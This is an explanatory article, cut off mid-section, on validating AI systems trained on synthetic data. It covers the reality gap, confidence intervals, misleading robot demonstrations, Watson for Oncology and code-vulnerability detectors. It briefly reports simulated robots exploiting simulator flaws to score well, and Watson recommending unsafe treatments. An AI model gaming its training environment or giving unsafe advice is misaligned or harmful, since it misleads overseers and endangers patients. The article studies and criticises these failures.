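# Validating AI systems trained on synthetic data against real-world behaviour

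## Synthetic data, the reality gap and the claim to be validated

Synthetic data are produced by a simulator, a generative model or a person inventing cases, rather than recorded from real events. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use them to train systems and, increasingly, to test them. A robot may practise in a physics simulator before it touches a real object, and a language model may learn from text that another language model wrote. Validation means gathering evidence that such a system also works outside those artificial surroundings, by meeting a stated standard under stated real conditions. More synthetic tests alone are not enough, because the test cases often share the assumptions behind the training cases.

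### Four kinds of synthetic data

A simulator computes data from a mathematical model of some part of the world. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) rendered hundreds of thousands of pictures of simple geometric objects on a tabletop and used the pictures to train a neural network to locate a given object.

Generative models learn from large collections of examples to produce text, images or sound. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) states that the data firm DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for Arcee's Trinity language models. About 6.5 trillion of these came from a model rephrasing existing web text. Such data are only partly artificial, because the rephrased text may keep facts from the original page.

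Experts also invent cases by hand. For *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (2025), Kapania, Ballard and colleagues interviewed 29 AI practitioners and responsible-AI specialists at 14 organisations in the United States. One described hiring cybersecurity experts to attack a system in conversation, each spending up to 45 minutes on a single test sample. A doctor who writes up an imaginary patient for a training set does similar work.

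The fourth kind is a simulated user or task environment, which produces data as the system acts. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on six open language models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a training stage of this kind. The largest model worked in a sandbox (a sealed-off computer), with a search engine, or with a simulated user (a language model playing the part of a person). A separate check scored the outcome, and training favoured the behaviour that succeeded. How faithfully a simulated user imitates a person is a separate question.

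### Why developers use them, and how much

Most accounts give cost as the first reason for using synthetic data. Practitioners told Kapania and colleagues that their teams needed thousands of test prompts within weeks, and that human reviewers could not score the outputs at that pace. Privacy is another reason. One practitioner's company had to delete real customer feedback after 30 days but could keep a synthetic version. In robotics, the reasons are often safety and time. A robot that learns by trial and error makes random movements that can damage hardware or injure people, and Tobin and colleagues point out that it may need hundreds of thousands or millions of attempts. A simulator can also label its data automatically, because the program that draws a cube already has the cube's coordinates, and it can produce on demand an event that a fleet of real machines would encounter once a year.

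The limited supply of human text also pushes language model developers towards synthetic data. The *AI Index Report 2026*, the yearly survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, cites projections that they could exhaust this supply between 2026 and 2032.

Kapania and colleagues' 2024 interviews found synthetic data in use at nearly every stage of development, though a sample of 29 people, mostly working with text, is better evidence of the range of uses than of their frequency. The K2-Horizon team, an open developer, generated roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, and four of its models share a corpus of 22 trillion tokens. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a wholly synthetic pre-training corpus derived from 50,000 Wikipedia articles, but the main model in its comparisons has only 600 million parameters. That fits the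 assessment of Stanford HAI, which found no definitive evidence that synthetic data can fully replace real data in pre-training and noted that the successes of synthetic-only training involve much smaller models. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) compared more than 1,000 trained models and found that good mixtures of real and synthetic data settled at about 30% rephrased text, while synthetic textbooks alone did notably worse on many kinds of text.

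The share of synthetic data used to train the best-known commercial models is not public. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of their training sets. *The Urgency of Standards for Synthetic Data* (Momha, 2026) explains that since 1 January 2026 a Californian law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI to disclose their use of synthetic data. The law firm Goodwin (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both posted documents in response, and that OpenAI's is a short summary.

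### The reality gap and its sources

The reality gap, or sim-to-real gap, is the difference between a system's performance under synthetic conditions and its performance under the real conditions it is meant for. If π stands for a policy (the learned rule by which a robot or agent chooses its next action) and J for its average score, then

gap = | J_synthetic(π) − J_real(π) |

A robot that succeeds in 95% of simulated attempts and 80% of real ones has a gap of 15 percentage points. Some writers call this the reality gap, but *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) calls it the performance gap and uses "reality gap" for the differences between simulation and the real world. The gap needs to be read alongside the real-world success rate, because a policy that fails every attempt in both settings has a gap of zero.

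Some of the gap comes from how simulated images look. Fast simulators render images as if through a perfect pinhole camera, without the lens flare, colour fringes or skewed motion that a real camera produces. Many also imitate sensor errors with random noise of constant strength, whereas a real depth camera's measurements become less precise with distance and are often missing at the edges of objects.

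Simplified physics contributes to the reality gap. Simulators usually treat bodies as perfectly rigid and reduce the contact between a robot's finger and a box to a few points, so a grasp that holds in simulation may slip in a warehouse. They also rarely model the battery. As a real battery drains or ages, its voltage drops, the motors lose torque, and a policy trained at full power commands movements the machine can no longer make.

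Human behaviour is even harder to reproduce. Aljalbout and colleagues write that people in robot simulators are typically simplified agents with preset movements and basic reactions. Synthetic text can also misrepresent how people behave. One practitioner interviewed by Kapania and colleagues observed that an average user would not ask a chatbot how to make a bomb; the harmful exchanges that occur naturally are subtler, such as those about bias between colleagues, and a generator has to be steered towards them.

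Synthetic data also leaves out situations that nobody thought to generate. Engineers often give a real robot a virtual wall that it may not cross, or a routine that brings it gently to a halt when the network drops out. The simulator seldom includes either, so the policy first encounters them in deployment. Unlike a wrong friction value, which engineers can correct once they measure friction, a missing situation can't be fixed by adjusting a setting.

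These errors do not simply average out, because training selects for behaviour that scores well, and behaviour that exploits a flaw in the simulator can score very well. *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (2026) cites work by Kadian and colleagues (2020) on simulated robots that took shortcuts through space no real robot could cross.

A system can also lose performance when every case is realistic but the proportions are wrong. Distribution shift is a difference between the mix of cases a system was trained or tested on and the mix it encounters in use. Suppose a parcel robot handles 99% of boxes correctly and 85% of soft bags. If the test contains 5% bags, its overall score is 98.3%. If the depot receives 30% bags, the score falls to 94.8%, even though the robot handles each kind of parcel as well as before.

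### Domain randomisation

Developers can respond to the gap by making the simulator more accurate or more varied. Domain randomisation makes it more varied by changing its settings between training examples, over so wide a range that reality looks to the system like one more variation.

Tobin and colleagues applied this randomisation to camera images. In every picture they varied the textures of the objects, table and floor, the number and position of the lights, and the number of irrelevant objects on the table, from none to ten. The textures were random colours, gradients and checks that were not meant to look realistic. They also moved the virtual camera within a box of 10 by 5 by 10 centimetres. The trained network located real objects with an average error of about 1.5 centimetres, and a robot could use it to grasp things in clutter. Randomisation made the transfer possible, but the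 error on real images was still three to five times the 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres measured on simulated ones.

Developers have since extended the technique to physical parameters such as mass, friction and delay, and have used it for walking robots, robot hands and racing drones. It still requires knowledge of the real world. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) explains that developers usually begin by calibrating the simulator against the physical system, so that the randomised range will cover real variation. Even Tobin and colleagues, who ignored realistic colour, placed their virtual camera roughly where the real one stood. Developers must also choose which factors to vary and by how much, and the method gives no protection against a factor they leave out.

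### Writing a claim that can be tested

"The robot can sort parcels" is not yet a claim that anyone could refute. It would be true of a machine that sorted one parcel, once. A testable version names the version of the system, the conditions, the measure, the threshold and the confidence required:

> With the arm, gripper and camera installed at the Hamburg depot, release 4.2 of the sorting policy places at least 98% of parcels in the correct chute at the first attempt and without human help. The claim covers parcels of 0.1 to 10 kg, in the mix that arrives during March, on day and night shifts. It is established if the lower end of a 95% confidence interval computed from a random sample of those parcels is above 98%.

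The release number matters because retraining produces a different policy, and the hardware matters because the reality gap depends on it. The choice of measure should be justified before the test. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that two policies with the same success rate can differ in how they fail, and a crushed parcel may matter far more to a depot than one in the wrong chute. The depot could add a second threshold for damage.

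A confidence interval is a range computed from a sample by a method that captures the true value at a stated rate, here 95% of the time. Suppose the robot sorts 985 of 1,000 sampled parcels correctly, a success rate p of 98.5%. For n independent cases the usual approximation is

p ± 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

which gives 97.7% to 99.3%. The measured rate beats the threshold, yet the claim is not established, because a true rate slightly under 98% could easily have produced the same sample. With 3,940 successes in 4,000 the rate is again 98.5%, the interval narrows to between 98.1% and 98.9%, and the claim stands. The formula assumes that the cases are independent. Twenty parcels in the same glossy wrapping from the same pallet count as twenty in the arithmetic and tell the tester little more than one or two would.

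The sample must also be held-out real data, meaning real cases that the developers used only for testing and not for training or tuning. The standard recipe for moving a robot out of simulation, as Aljalbout and colleagues describe it, includes trying the policy in the real environment, adjusting the simulator based on the results and training again. This is sensible, but the trials that guided the adjustment are then part of the tuning, so the final claim needs fresh trials. Synthetic test cases cannot replace real ones. Some of the practitioners whom Kapania and colleagues interviewed used the same or similar models to generate both training and test data, in which case anything the generator leaves out is missing from both.

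The 2017 tabletop experiment is a good early example of a specified test. It used 480 real webcam images of eight objects, 60 of each, taken at 70 to 105 centimetres, with true positions measured on a grid. A third of the images showed the object alone, a third added other objects, and a third also hid part of the object. Reporting results for each slice (subset) revealed differences that the overall average error of 1.5 centimetres conceals: the average was 0.7 centimetres for a hexagonal prism alone and 3.2 for a partly hidden tetrahedron. However, for each object and condition, the published results give the better of two ways of starting the training, which suggests that the real images were used to help choose between them. If so, the images were not strictly held out, and the published errors are slightly too low.

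### Three separate questions

People often treat three questions as one: whether synthetic data resemble real data, whether a system trained on them works on real cases, and whether it keeps working over time. Evidence on one question is weak evidence on the others.

Ari Morcos, who runs DatologyAI, said in WBUR's radio interview *What happens when you train your AI on AI-generated data?* that synthetic data are useful so long as they reflect the underlying reality. Developers can check this by comparing the synthetic and real data statistically, but in the interviews by Kapania and colleagues the most common method was reading through examples, which participants called "eyeballing". This does catch some faults. One practitioner had asked a model for test prompts reflecting different social identities and found that "all the responses were about tacos", because a single example in the instructions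 had mentioned Mexican food. But developers cannot tell from reading examples how a system trained on the data will perform.

Synthetic data can look unrealistic and still train a system that works on real cases. Tobin and colleagues' checkered tables looked nothing like real ones, yet the network still found real objects. Truong and colleagues (2022) suggest that a cruder simulator can even improve a robot's navigation in real buildings. Fidelity means resemblance in the respects that matter for the task, so it may be quite different from looking real. Only trials on real cases can show which respects matter.

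Those trials also reflect the conditions when they were run. Gears wear, motors and sensors behave differently as the temperature changes, and the goods people send vary with the season, so a random sample of parcels from March, however large, supports a claim only about March.

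## What a successful demonstration does and does not show

A demonstration of a parcel-handling robot is weaker evidence than a test on a random sample of a depot's parcels, because the person giving the demonstration usually chooses the parcels, the lighting and when to start. Under those conditions, a mediocre robot can perform as well as an excellent one.

### Doyle's catch

Alderson and Doyle (2010), in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, observed that simulation and rapid prototyping had made it "relatively easy to demonstrate almost anything, provided that conditions are made sufficiently idealized". They were engineers writing about large networks, not machine learning. David Woods, a safety researcher at Ohio State University, later named the observation Doyle's catch and explained that, because the real world is far from ideal,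 a system needs enough robustness to close the gap between the demonstration and real-world use.

Alderson and Doyle argue that most of the complexity in an advanced system, including backups, sensors and feedback loops, exists to keep it working when something varies. Only a small fraction is needed to make the basic function work under ideal conditions. A demonstrator can therefore leave out most of the eventual machine without the audience noticing.

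Alderson and Doyle also define a property of a system as robust if it stays the same under a set of perturbations. By this definition, the claim "our robot is robust" is incomplete because it specifies the system but not the property, the perturbations or the measure.

Woods, in *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy*, writes that a system's performance collapses suddenly when events at the edge of the ideal conditions challenge its boundaries. He calls this brittleness. If he is right, a long run of successes well inside the boundary does not show how close the boundary is. He adds that people have discounted the problem because they believed the next technical advance would remove it. Woods (2015), in *Releasing the Adaptive Power of Human Systems*, dated one such promise to 1984: "A little more technology will be enough, this time".

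The argument that successful demonstrations can mislead rests on engineering reasoning and accidents such as the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. It includes no measurement of how often demonstrations mislead. A buyer has good reason to ask for numbers, but can't conclude from this argument that any particular system will fail.

### What twenty successes in twenty trials establish

If a robot succeeds in all 20 trials in front of an audience, the approximate confidence interval in the previous section does not work. Because p = 1, the term p(1 − p) is zero, so the interval has no width and the robot appears to be perfect.

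A better method asks how high the true failure rate f could be before 20 straight successes became surprising. If the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 20, the bound is 13.9%. A robot that fails about one time in seven would complete a 20-trial demonstration without a failure about one time in 20.

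The bound is roughly 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3 and, for small f, the natural logarithm of 1 − f is close to −f.

| Trials, all successful | Exact 95% upper bound on failure rate | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | not usable |
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The same formula gives the number of trials needed to support a claimed failure rate. To support a rate below 2%, which the Hamburg depot wanted, the robot needs 149 trials without a failure. For a rate below one in 1,000, it needs about 3,000, and very few demonstrations run that long.

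These bounds assume independent trials, but demonstrations often repeat nearly the same trial. If the robot handles four objects five times each, the effective number of trials is commonly approximated as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the total number of trials, m is the number of repeats per object, and ρ measures how strongly the repeats agree. With ρ = 0.5, the 20 trials count as about 6.7, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 14% to about 36%. With ρ = 1, they count as four. Alderson and Doyle cite the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket as an expensive example of wrongly assuming independence. When a software fault crashed the main flight computer, control passed to a backup that the same fault had crashed moments earlier.

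The bounds also apply only to the conditions of the demonstration. The parcel robot in the previous section handled 99% of boxes and 85% of soft bags correctly. Its chance of handling 20 parcels without an error is 0.99²⁰, or 82%, if they are all boxes. With the depot's real mix, in which 30% of parcels are bags, the chance is 34%, and with bags alone it is 4%. No formula applied to the results from 20 boxes can reveal the robot's weakness with bags. Including a few harder cases would not be enough for a system with many interacting variables, because it can fail in combinations too rare to appear in any practical number of trials.

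### The best take and the long task

On film, even the number of trials is usually missing. If a system succeeds with probability s on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

A robot that works 30% of the time has an 83% chance of producing at least one good take in five tries, and a 97% chance in ten. The clip could look exactly like one from a robot that works 95% of the time.

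A team can show only its successful takes without being dishonest. Filming until the robot succeeds is ordinary practice for a promotional video. Selection can also happen earlier, when a team tries ten tasks and films the two that went best, or trains several versions of a policy and brings the one that performed well that morning. An uncut video rules out edits within a take, but viewers can't tell from it how many takes there were.

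A clip of one step also makes a system look more reliable than it is at the whole task. If a task has 20 steps, each step works 95% of the time and any failure ends the attempt, the system completes the task 0.95²⁰ of the time, or about 36%. Completing it 90% of the time would require about 99.5% reliability per step.

Recovering from errors can greatly improve this result. If the robot can notice a failed step and retry it once, with the same 95% chance of success, each step works 99.75% of the time and the whole task about 95% of the time. Seeing a robot fail a step and recover is therefore a good sign for a buyer, but an editor is quite likely to cut that footage.

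### Why viewers expect too much

People also take success on one task as evidence of success on tasks they have not seen. This works fairly well for judging other people, since someone who can answer college physics questions can nearly always do elementary arithmetic. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) calls this kind of inference the human generalization function and measures it for large language models.

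Participants recruited through Prolific, an online survey platform, first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a particular question correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey produced 18,972 such examples, with questions drawn from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks and covering subjects from law to logic puzzles.

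Most randomly chosen pairs of questions didn't change anyone's estimate, so the researchers steered the survey towards pairs that would. They then trained BERT, a small language model, to predict from the text whether a person would revise the estimate. It scored 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so people's generalisations follow a pattern.

A language model that answers one question correctly can still fail a simpler or very similar one. Llama-2 70B, one of the models in the study, correctly worked out an economic quantity but got a basic arithmetic problem wrong. It also correctly identified which footballer was playing in which position, then failed on an almost identically worded problem. In both cases, participants who saw the correct answer had become more confident that the model would get the second question right.

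A more capable model can therefore do worse in use. Vafa and colleagues give an example with two models, to which we can add numbers. Model A answers only arithmetic questions, and gets them all right. Model B answers all arithmetic and multivariable calculus questions correctly, but fails at single-variable calculus. A user who understands A's limits gives it 100 arithmetic questions and gets 100 right answers. After seeing B handle the hardest material, the user gives it 100 questions of each of the three kinds, and B gets the 100 single-variable questions wrong.

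To look for this effect in real models, the researchers scored eight of them against the predicted beliefs. For each question, let y be 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if not, and let b be the person's belief, from 0 to 1, that it will. The score before rescaling is

y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

The weight α is how much it matters to doubt the model when it is wrong. A weight of 1 suits someone who will use the model whenever they think it is more likely than not to be right (a 50% threshold), and a weight of 99 suits someone who insists on 99% confidence. GPT-4, which did best on ordinary benchmarks, had the best score at the 50% threshold, with 0.569 against 0.528 for the runner-up. At the 99% threshold it had the worst score of the eight models, 0.379, while the much smaller Alpaca had the best, 0.392.

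That reversal at the strict end deserves some caution because the gap is about one hundredth, it comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the beliefs are BERT's estimates of what people would think. Participants also saw just one answer before revising their expectations, and Vafa and colleagues note that people's expectations may change as they come to understand these models better. A small follow-up on chemistry and logic questions gives some further support for the underlying mismatch. When participants confidently expected a right answer, they were correct more often about other people than about language models. None of the participants watched robots, but a viewer who sees a robot hand do something difficult probably makes the same kind of inference.

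### The Rubik's-cube hand

In October 2019 OpenAI released a video of a five-fingered robot hand solving a Rubik's cube. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) describe how they trained the hand's neural networks entirely in simulation, using a form of domain randomisation that adjusts itself. Training starts in a single fixed simulation. Each time the network reaches a set level of performance, the program widens the range of some property, such as the cube's size or the friction of the fingers.

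For the final tests, the hand started with a solved cube and scrambled it in a fixed sequence of 26 face rotations and 17 flips of the whole cube. Scrambling a cube this way is as hard for the hand as solving it, and easier for staff to set up correctly. Each policy had ten trials. Four of the five published results are below.

| Training | How the system sensed the cube's faces | Average moves completed | Trials reaching half the sequence | Trials completing it |
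|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set randomisation, two weeks | sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic randomisation, two weeks | sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic randomisation, months | sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Same policy as the row above | cameras only | 12.8 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

OpenAI's 2019 announcement, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand*, gives a success rate of 60% for scrambles that take 15 rotations to undo and 20% for the hardest scrambles, which take 26. Both figures match the research paper, but they come from the same ten trials. Six trials got at least halfway through the sequence, and two of those six finished it. The exact 95% confidence intervals are 26% to 88% for the easier case and 3% to 56% for the harder one, and both apply only to this sequence on this machine.

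Two completions in ten attempts imply that each of the 43 moves worked about 96% of the time on average, so a clip of a single rotation would have looked close to flawless. OpenAI reports that the network was much more likely to fail during the first few moves, while it was still adapting to the physical cube. When the hand turned the wrong face, it would usually turn it back and carry on.

The sensors in the cube caused much of the argument that followed. Cameras located the cube in the hand, but in the best-performing trials, electronics that the team had built into the cube measured the angles of its faces and sent them over Bluetooth. Wiltz (2019), in *Rubik's Cube Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI Community*, reports the objections of the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Marcus pointed out that an existing algorithm chose the moves and the hand only carried them out. He also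 objected to the low success rate on hard scrambles, the modified equipment, and the lack of evidence that the skill extended to other objects.

Wojciech Zaremba, OpenAI's head of robotics, replied that the team did have results without the sensors, though weaker ones. Marcus then wrote that the success rate without sensors was zero for the full task, and Zaremba answered "Not true Gary." The published results support Marcus on this point, since the cameras-only system completed none of its ten trials, but it got halfway twice, which supports Zaremba's earlier statement. Ten failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%, so these trials could not settle whether the system was able to complete the full task without the sensors.

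OpenAI had disclosed the move-choosing algorithm in both documents, and Akkaya and colleagues state plainly that they were working on sensing and control. Marcus complained, with some reason, that a non-expert would take "solving" to mean something else. The Next Web, a technology news site, cites a *Washington Post* headline that said the hand had learned to solve the cube "on its Own – Just Like A Human". Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, called the criticism "bad faith", although Marcus had described the work itself as impressive. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University said that he liked demonstrations in general and found the research interesting, but objected to "weapons-grade press releases" as the main way of spreading it.

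The paper's less famous results are more useful to anyone buying a system trained in simulation, because they show that the policy with the higher simulated score can perform worse in reality. On a simpler task, turning a block to a series of target positions, the team counted successes in a row, up to a maximum of 50. A policy trained with hand-set randomisation averaged 42.5 in simulation and 2.7 on the real hand. One trained for the same time with automatic randomisation averaged 40.5 in simulation and 13.3 on the real hand.

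The team also reran a policy from an earlier publication, where it had averaged 18.8 successes on the real hand. On the updated equipment it averaged 4.0. Akkaya and colleagues presume that changes to the hardware and the simulation caused the drop. A buyer who had watched the earlier demonstration would have learned little about how the updated machine would perform a year or so later.

### What one success can prove

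A demonstration is very good evidence that something is possible. If people believe a task can't be done, a single genuine success shows they are wrong, even without a confidence interval. The robot hand in OpenAI's video was a 15-year-old design, and in July 2018 the team could only get it to manipulate a plain block. Two completed sequences showed that networks with no real-world training data could control the hand through 43 delicate moves. The sensors in the cube do little to weaken that evidence, because the claim is about control. Dmitry Berenson, a specialist in robot manipulation at the University of Michigan, said in MIT Technology Review's *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik’s Cube* that rotating the parts of the cube was much harder than turning a whole cube over.

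A successful demonstration does not by itself prove that a particular method caused the success. In the table above, the policies in the top two rows had the same training time and computing power, and achieved 1.8 and 3.8 moves. The increase to 26.8 came after months of training on a larger scale, so automatic randomisation cannot account for all of it.

Some tests only need to show whether something is possible. If a tester wants to know whether an AI system can do something dangerous at all, one success in 100 attempts is a serious result, and the 99 failures offer limited reassurance. A parcel depot needs a system that works reliably, so it would reject one with the same record.

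### What to ask about a demonstration

A report of a successful demonstration should include the number of attempts and the outcome of each, counting rehearsals and earlier versions, because a best take is selected from all of them. Ten trials per policy is a small number, but OpenAI published it, so readers can calculate a confidence interval.

It matters who chose the conditions of a demonstration. The cube's scrambling sequence came from the random generator that the World Cube Association uses for competitions, which is a good safeguard against picking an easy one. The team chose everything else. The hand worked inside a purpose-built cage, with a motion-capture system tracking its fingertips. Even the cube tracked only by cameras had a corner cut out of each centre sticker so that the software could tell which way the face was turned. A buyer can ask to bring their own objects and choose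 them on the day.

A demonstration's success rate depends on how much people helped, including by controlling the system remotely, resetting the scene or choosing when to start. It also depends on what counts as a failure. When OpenAI's robot hand dropped a Rubik's Cube, OpenAI counted the attempt as failed, while noting that the system would continue solving if someone put the cube back in the hand. A company that counted such attempts as successes could have published a much higher rate for the same machine.

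OpenAI described its video of the robotic hand fully solving a Rubik's Cube as real-time and unedited. Other footage showed the hand coping with a rubber glove, tied fingers, a blanket and prods from a toy giraffe. Liang and Kurenkov, in *OpenAI's dexterous robotic hand*, note how strongly the company emphasised robustness based on tests like these. The research paper reports that the hand still managed several moves under each disturbance, but that the team did not quantify the results. The tests therefore specify the perturbations but lack the measure that Alderson and Doyle's definition of robustness also requires.

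Finally, a success is stronger evidence if the team set the terms of the test before the first trial. For the cube, those terms were the sequence, the number of trials, the two thresholds for success, and a limit of 128 seconds for each move. A team that sets the terms afterwards can nearly always find a version of the test that it passed. If a seller has not set them, the buyer can write them down, along with the software's release number, and ask to see the demonstration again.

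## Three documented failures: cancer advice, software flaws and faked media

A published test on hundreds of cases can mislead as badly as a demonstration if it measures the wrong thing or takes its cases from the same source as the training data. Tests of IBM's cancer adviser, Watson for Oncology, measured the wrong thing. Neural networks that search code for security flaws, and others that detect faked media, did very well on test cases from familiar sources but little better than guessing on real ones.

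### Watson for Oncology

In 2012 IBM and Memorial Sloan Kettering (MSK), a cancer hospital in New York, agreed to train IBM's Watson software to help choose cancer treatments. Doctors entered a patient's details into the resulting product, Watson for Oncology, which sorted possible treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". IBM began selling it in Asia a few years later.

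Much of what the public knows about the training comes from STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018). The medical news site had seen parts of two slide presentations that Andrew Norden, then deputy chief health officer of IBM Watson Health, gave in June and July 2017. According to the slides, MSK doctors invented the patients that Watson learned from. The number of cases for each of the eight cancers listed ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer. One or two doctors per cancer trained the system to recommend treatments. Norden noted that nobody had taken statistical advice on how many cases it needed.

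MSK told STAT that the developers started with real historical patients, and that IBM then decided invented ones were more suitable. MSK argued that old records reflect old standards of care and show only how one hospital treated people, whereas an invented case can include the newest treatments and several options. That is a reasonable argument for writing cases by hand, but IBM publicly described the training differently. John Kelly, a senior vice president, said in 2018 that Watson "has ingested all of the Memorial Sloan data, historic patients and results".

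IBM could point to high rates of agreement with doctors. In a typical concordance study, researchers entered a hospital's past patients into Watson and counted how often its acceptable options included the treatment that the hospital's doctors had chosen. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* cites agreement in India of 93% for breast cancer and 96.4% for lung cancer. Other hospitals got much lower figures. Wu, Aseem and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, reviewed 26 studies of Watson for Oncology, including these:

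| Country | Cancer | Patients | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | breast | 638 | 93% |
| China | colorectal | 250 | 91% |
| China | lung | 165 | 73.3% |
| China | gastric | 235 | 54.5% |
| South Korea | breast | 95 | 23.2% |
| China | gastric | 42 | 11.9% |

Some of this spread is due to small samples. The 11.9% in the last row represents five patients, and the same study found 95.8% agreement for ovarian cancer, based on 24 patients. Agreement also varied with disease stage. The 91% for colorectal cancer comes from a Shanghai hospital, where *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* reports 94% agreement for stage III rectal cancer and 72% for stage II.

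The rule for counting agreement matters even more. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) includes complete results for 1,738 patients from seven studies. The doctors' choice was one of Watson's "recommended" treatments for 55% of these patients. If treatments Watson listed "for consideration" also count as agreement, the figure rises to 84%.

Many disagreements had little to do with the quality of the advice. *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2020) covers the 235 gastric cancer patients in the table, who were treated in Qingdao. Fifty-five of them received SOX, a drug combination that is common in China but that Watson did not offer. Adding SOX to Watson's list would have raised agreement from 54.5% to 77.9%. But the researchers excluded 63 patients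 whose cases were outside Watson's scope, and counting those as failures would lower agreement from 54.5% to 43%.

Even perfect agreement would not show that patients did better. If Watson lists the treatment the doctor has already chosen, the patient gets the same treatment. Watson can improve treatment only when its advice differs from the doctor's choice and changes the doctor's mind, but a concordance study counts every such case against Watson. The study also counts every disagreement equally. At 93% agreement, Watson and the doctors differed on about 45 of the 638 Indian patients, and the percentage would be the same whether Watson's alternatives were as good as the doctors' choices or dangerous.

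Agreement can also rise because doctors defer to the software. Wu and colleagues include an American study of 88 breast cancer cases, in which specialists' treatment choices matched Watson's advice 80.8% of the time, whether or not they had seen it. Doctors new to breast cancer matched it 62.5% of the time without seeing it and 87.9% of the time after seeing it. They may have learned something useful from the advice or simply followed it.

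A few studies did look at survival. In Qingdao, patients whose treatment matched Watson's options survived an average of 30.0 months, against 16.4 months for the others. But the doctors entered these patients into Watson after treating them, so the study could not show what happens when doctors follow its advice. Also, 21% of the matched patients had stage I or II cancer, compared with 8% of the rest. The survival gap remained after Tian and colleagues adjusted for stage and two other features of the tumour. However, doctors may give unusual treatments to patients who are already doing badly, and an adjustment can only correct for recorded differences.

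Inside IBM, Norden wrote that the concordance studies had been "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely". According to the slides, company specialists and customers had also found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". In one case, Watson recommended chemotherapy plus the drug bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. The drug carries a warning that it can cause fatal haemorrhage and that doctors should not give it to patients with serious bleeding.

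IBM rejected the account as "not an accurate or timely representation", according to Morris (2018) in *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds*. The company said it had issued 11 software releases in the previous year and that 230 hospitals used its oncology and genomics products. MSK believed the case of the bleeding man came from a system test and did not involve a real patient. STAT found no mention of patient harm in the documents. Morris goes further, writing that no patients were harmed, but a lack of reports in two slide presentations can't establish that.

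A hospital could have run a fairly simple check before buying Watson. It could have recorded its own doctors' decisions for 100 consecutive real patients before seeing Watson's, then asked outside specialists to rate both sets as acceptable or unsafe without knowing which was which. By the rule of three, a sample of 100 would very probably include at least one unsafe recommendation if 3% or more were unsafe. Checking Watson's recommendations against a list of official drug warnings would have caught the bevacizumab error with even less work.

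Such a check could find dangerous advice, but only a trial that follows patients forward in time could show a benefit. Norden thought running a rigorous study while IBM was selling the product "could be embarrassing at best".

### Detectors of software vulnerabilities

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can exploit. In a buffer overflow, for example, the program writes more data into a region of memory than the region can hold. Large projects contain too many functions (named blocks of code) for people to inspect them all closely, so researchers trained neural networks to estimate the probability that a piece of code is vulnerable.

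*VulDeePecker* (2018) presented what its developers called the first deep-learning system for detecting software vulnerabilities. When they compared it with other tools on four vulnerabilities, one of those tools found a single flaw and the others found none. In their main tests, 86.9% of the code that VulDeePecker flagged was vulnerable.

Most of this training material was much simpler than real software. One source was SARD, which includes many artificial programs written to illustrate known types of flaw. Another was the National Vulnerability Database, which lists flaws in real products, but people had often removed the surrounding code from its examples and simplified them. In one typical training example, a function of about ten lines moves a pointer along a piece of text and then releases memory from the wrong place. A real flaw found in a Linux networking program in 2020 was also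 easy to fix, but finding it required working out how several variables and functions affected each other.

In *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection*, Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues (2020) tested VulDeePecker and three other detectors on real projects. They collected security patches from the Chromium browser and the Debian version of the Linux kernel. When a patch changed a function, they labelled the old version vulnerable, and labelled the new version and the unchanged functions around it clean. This produced 18,169 examples, 9.16% of them labelled vulnerable. Some labels are probably wrong, because a security patch may also change harmless functions, and an unchanged function may contain a flaw that nobody has found. But the code and the rarity of flaws in it are much closer to what a detector would face in use.

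The researchers scored each detector with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged functions that are really vulnerable) with recall (the share of vulnerable functions that the detector flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

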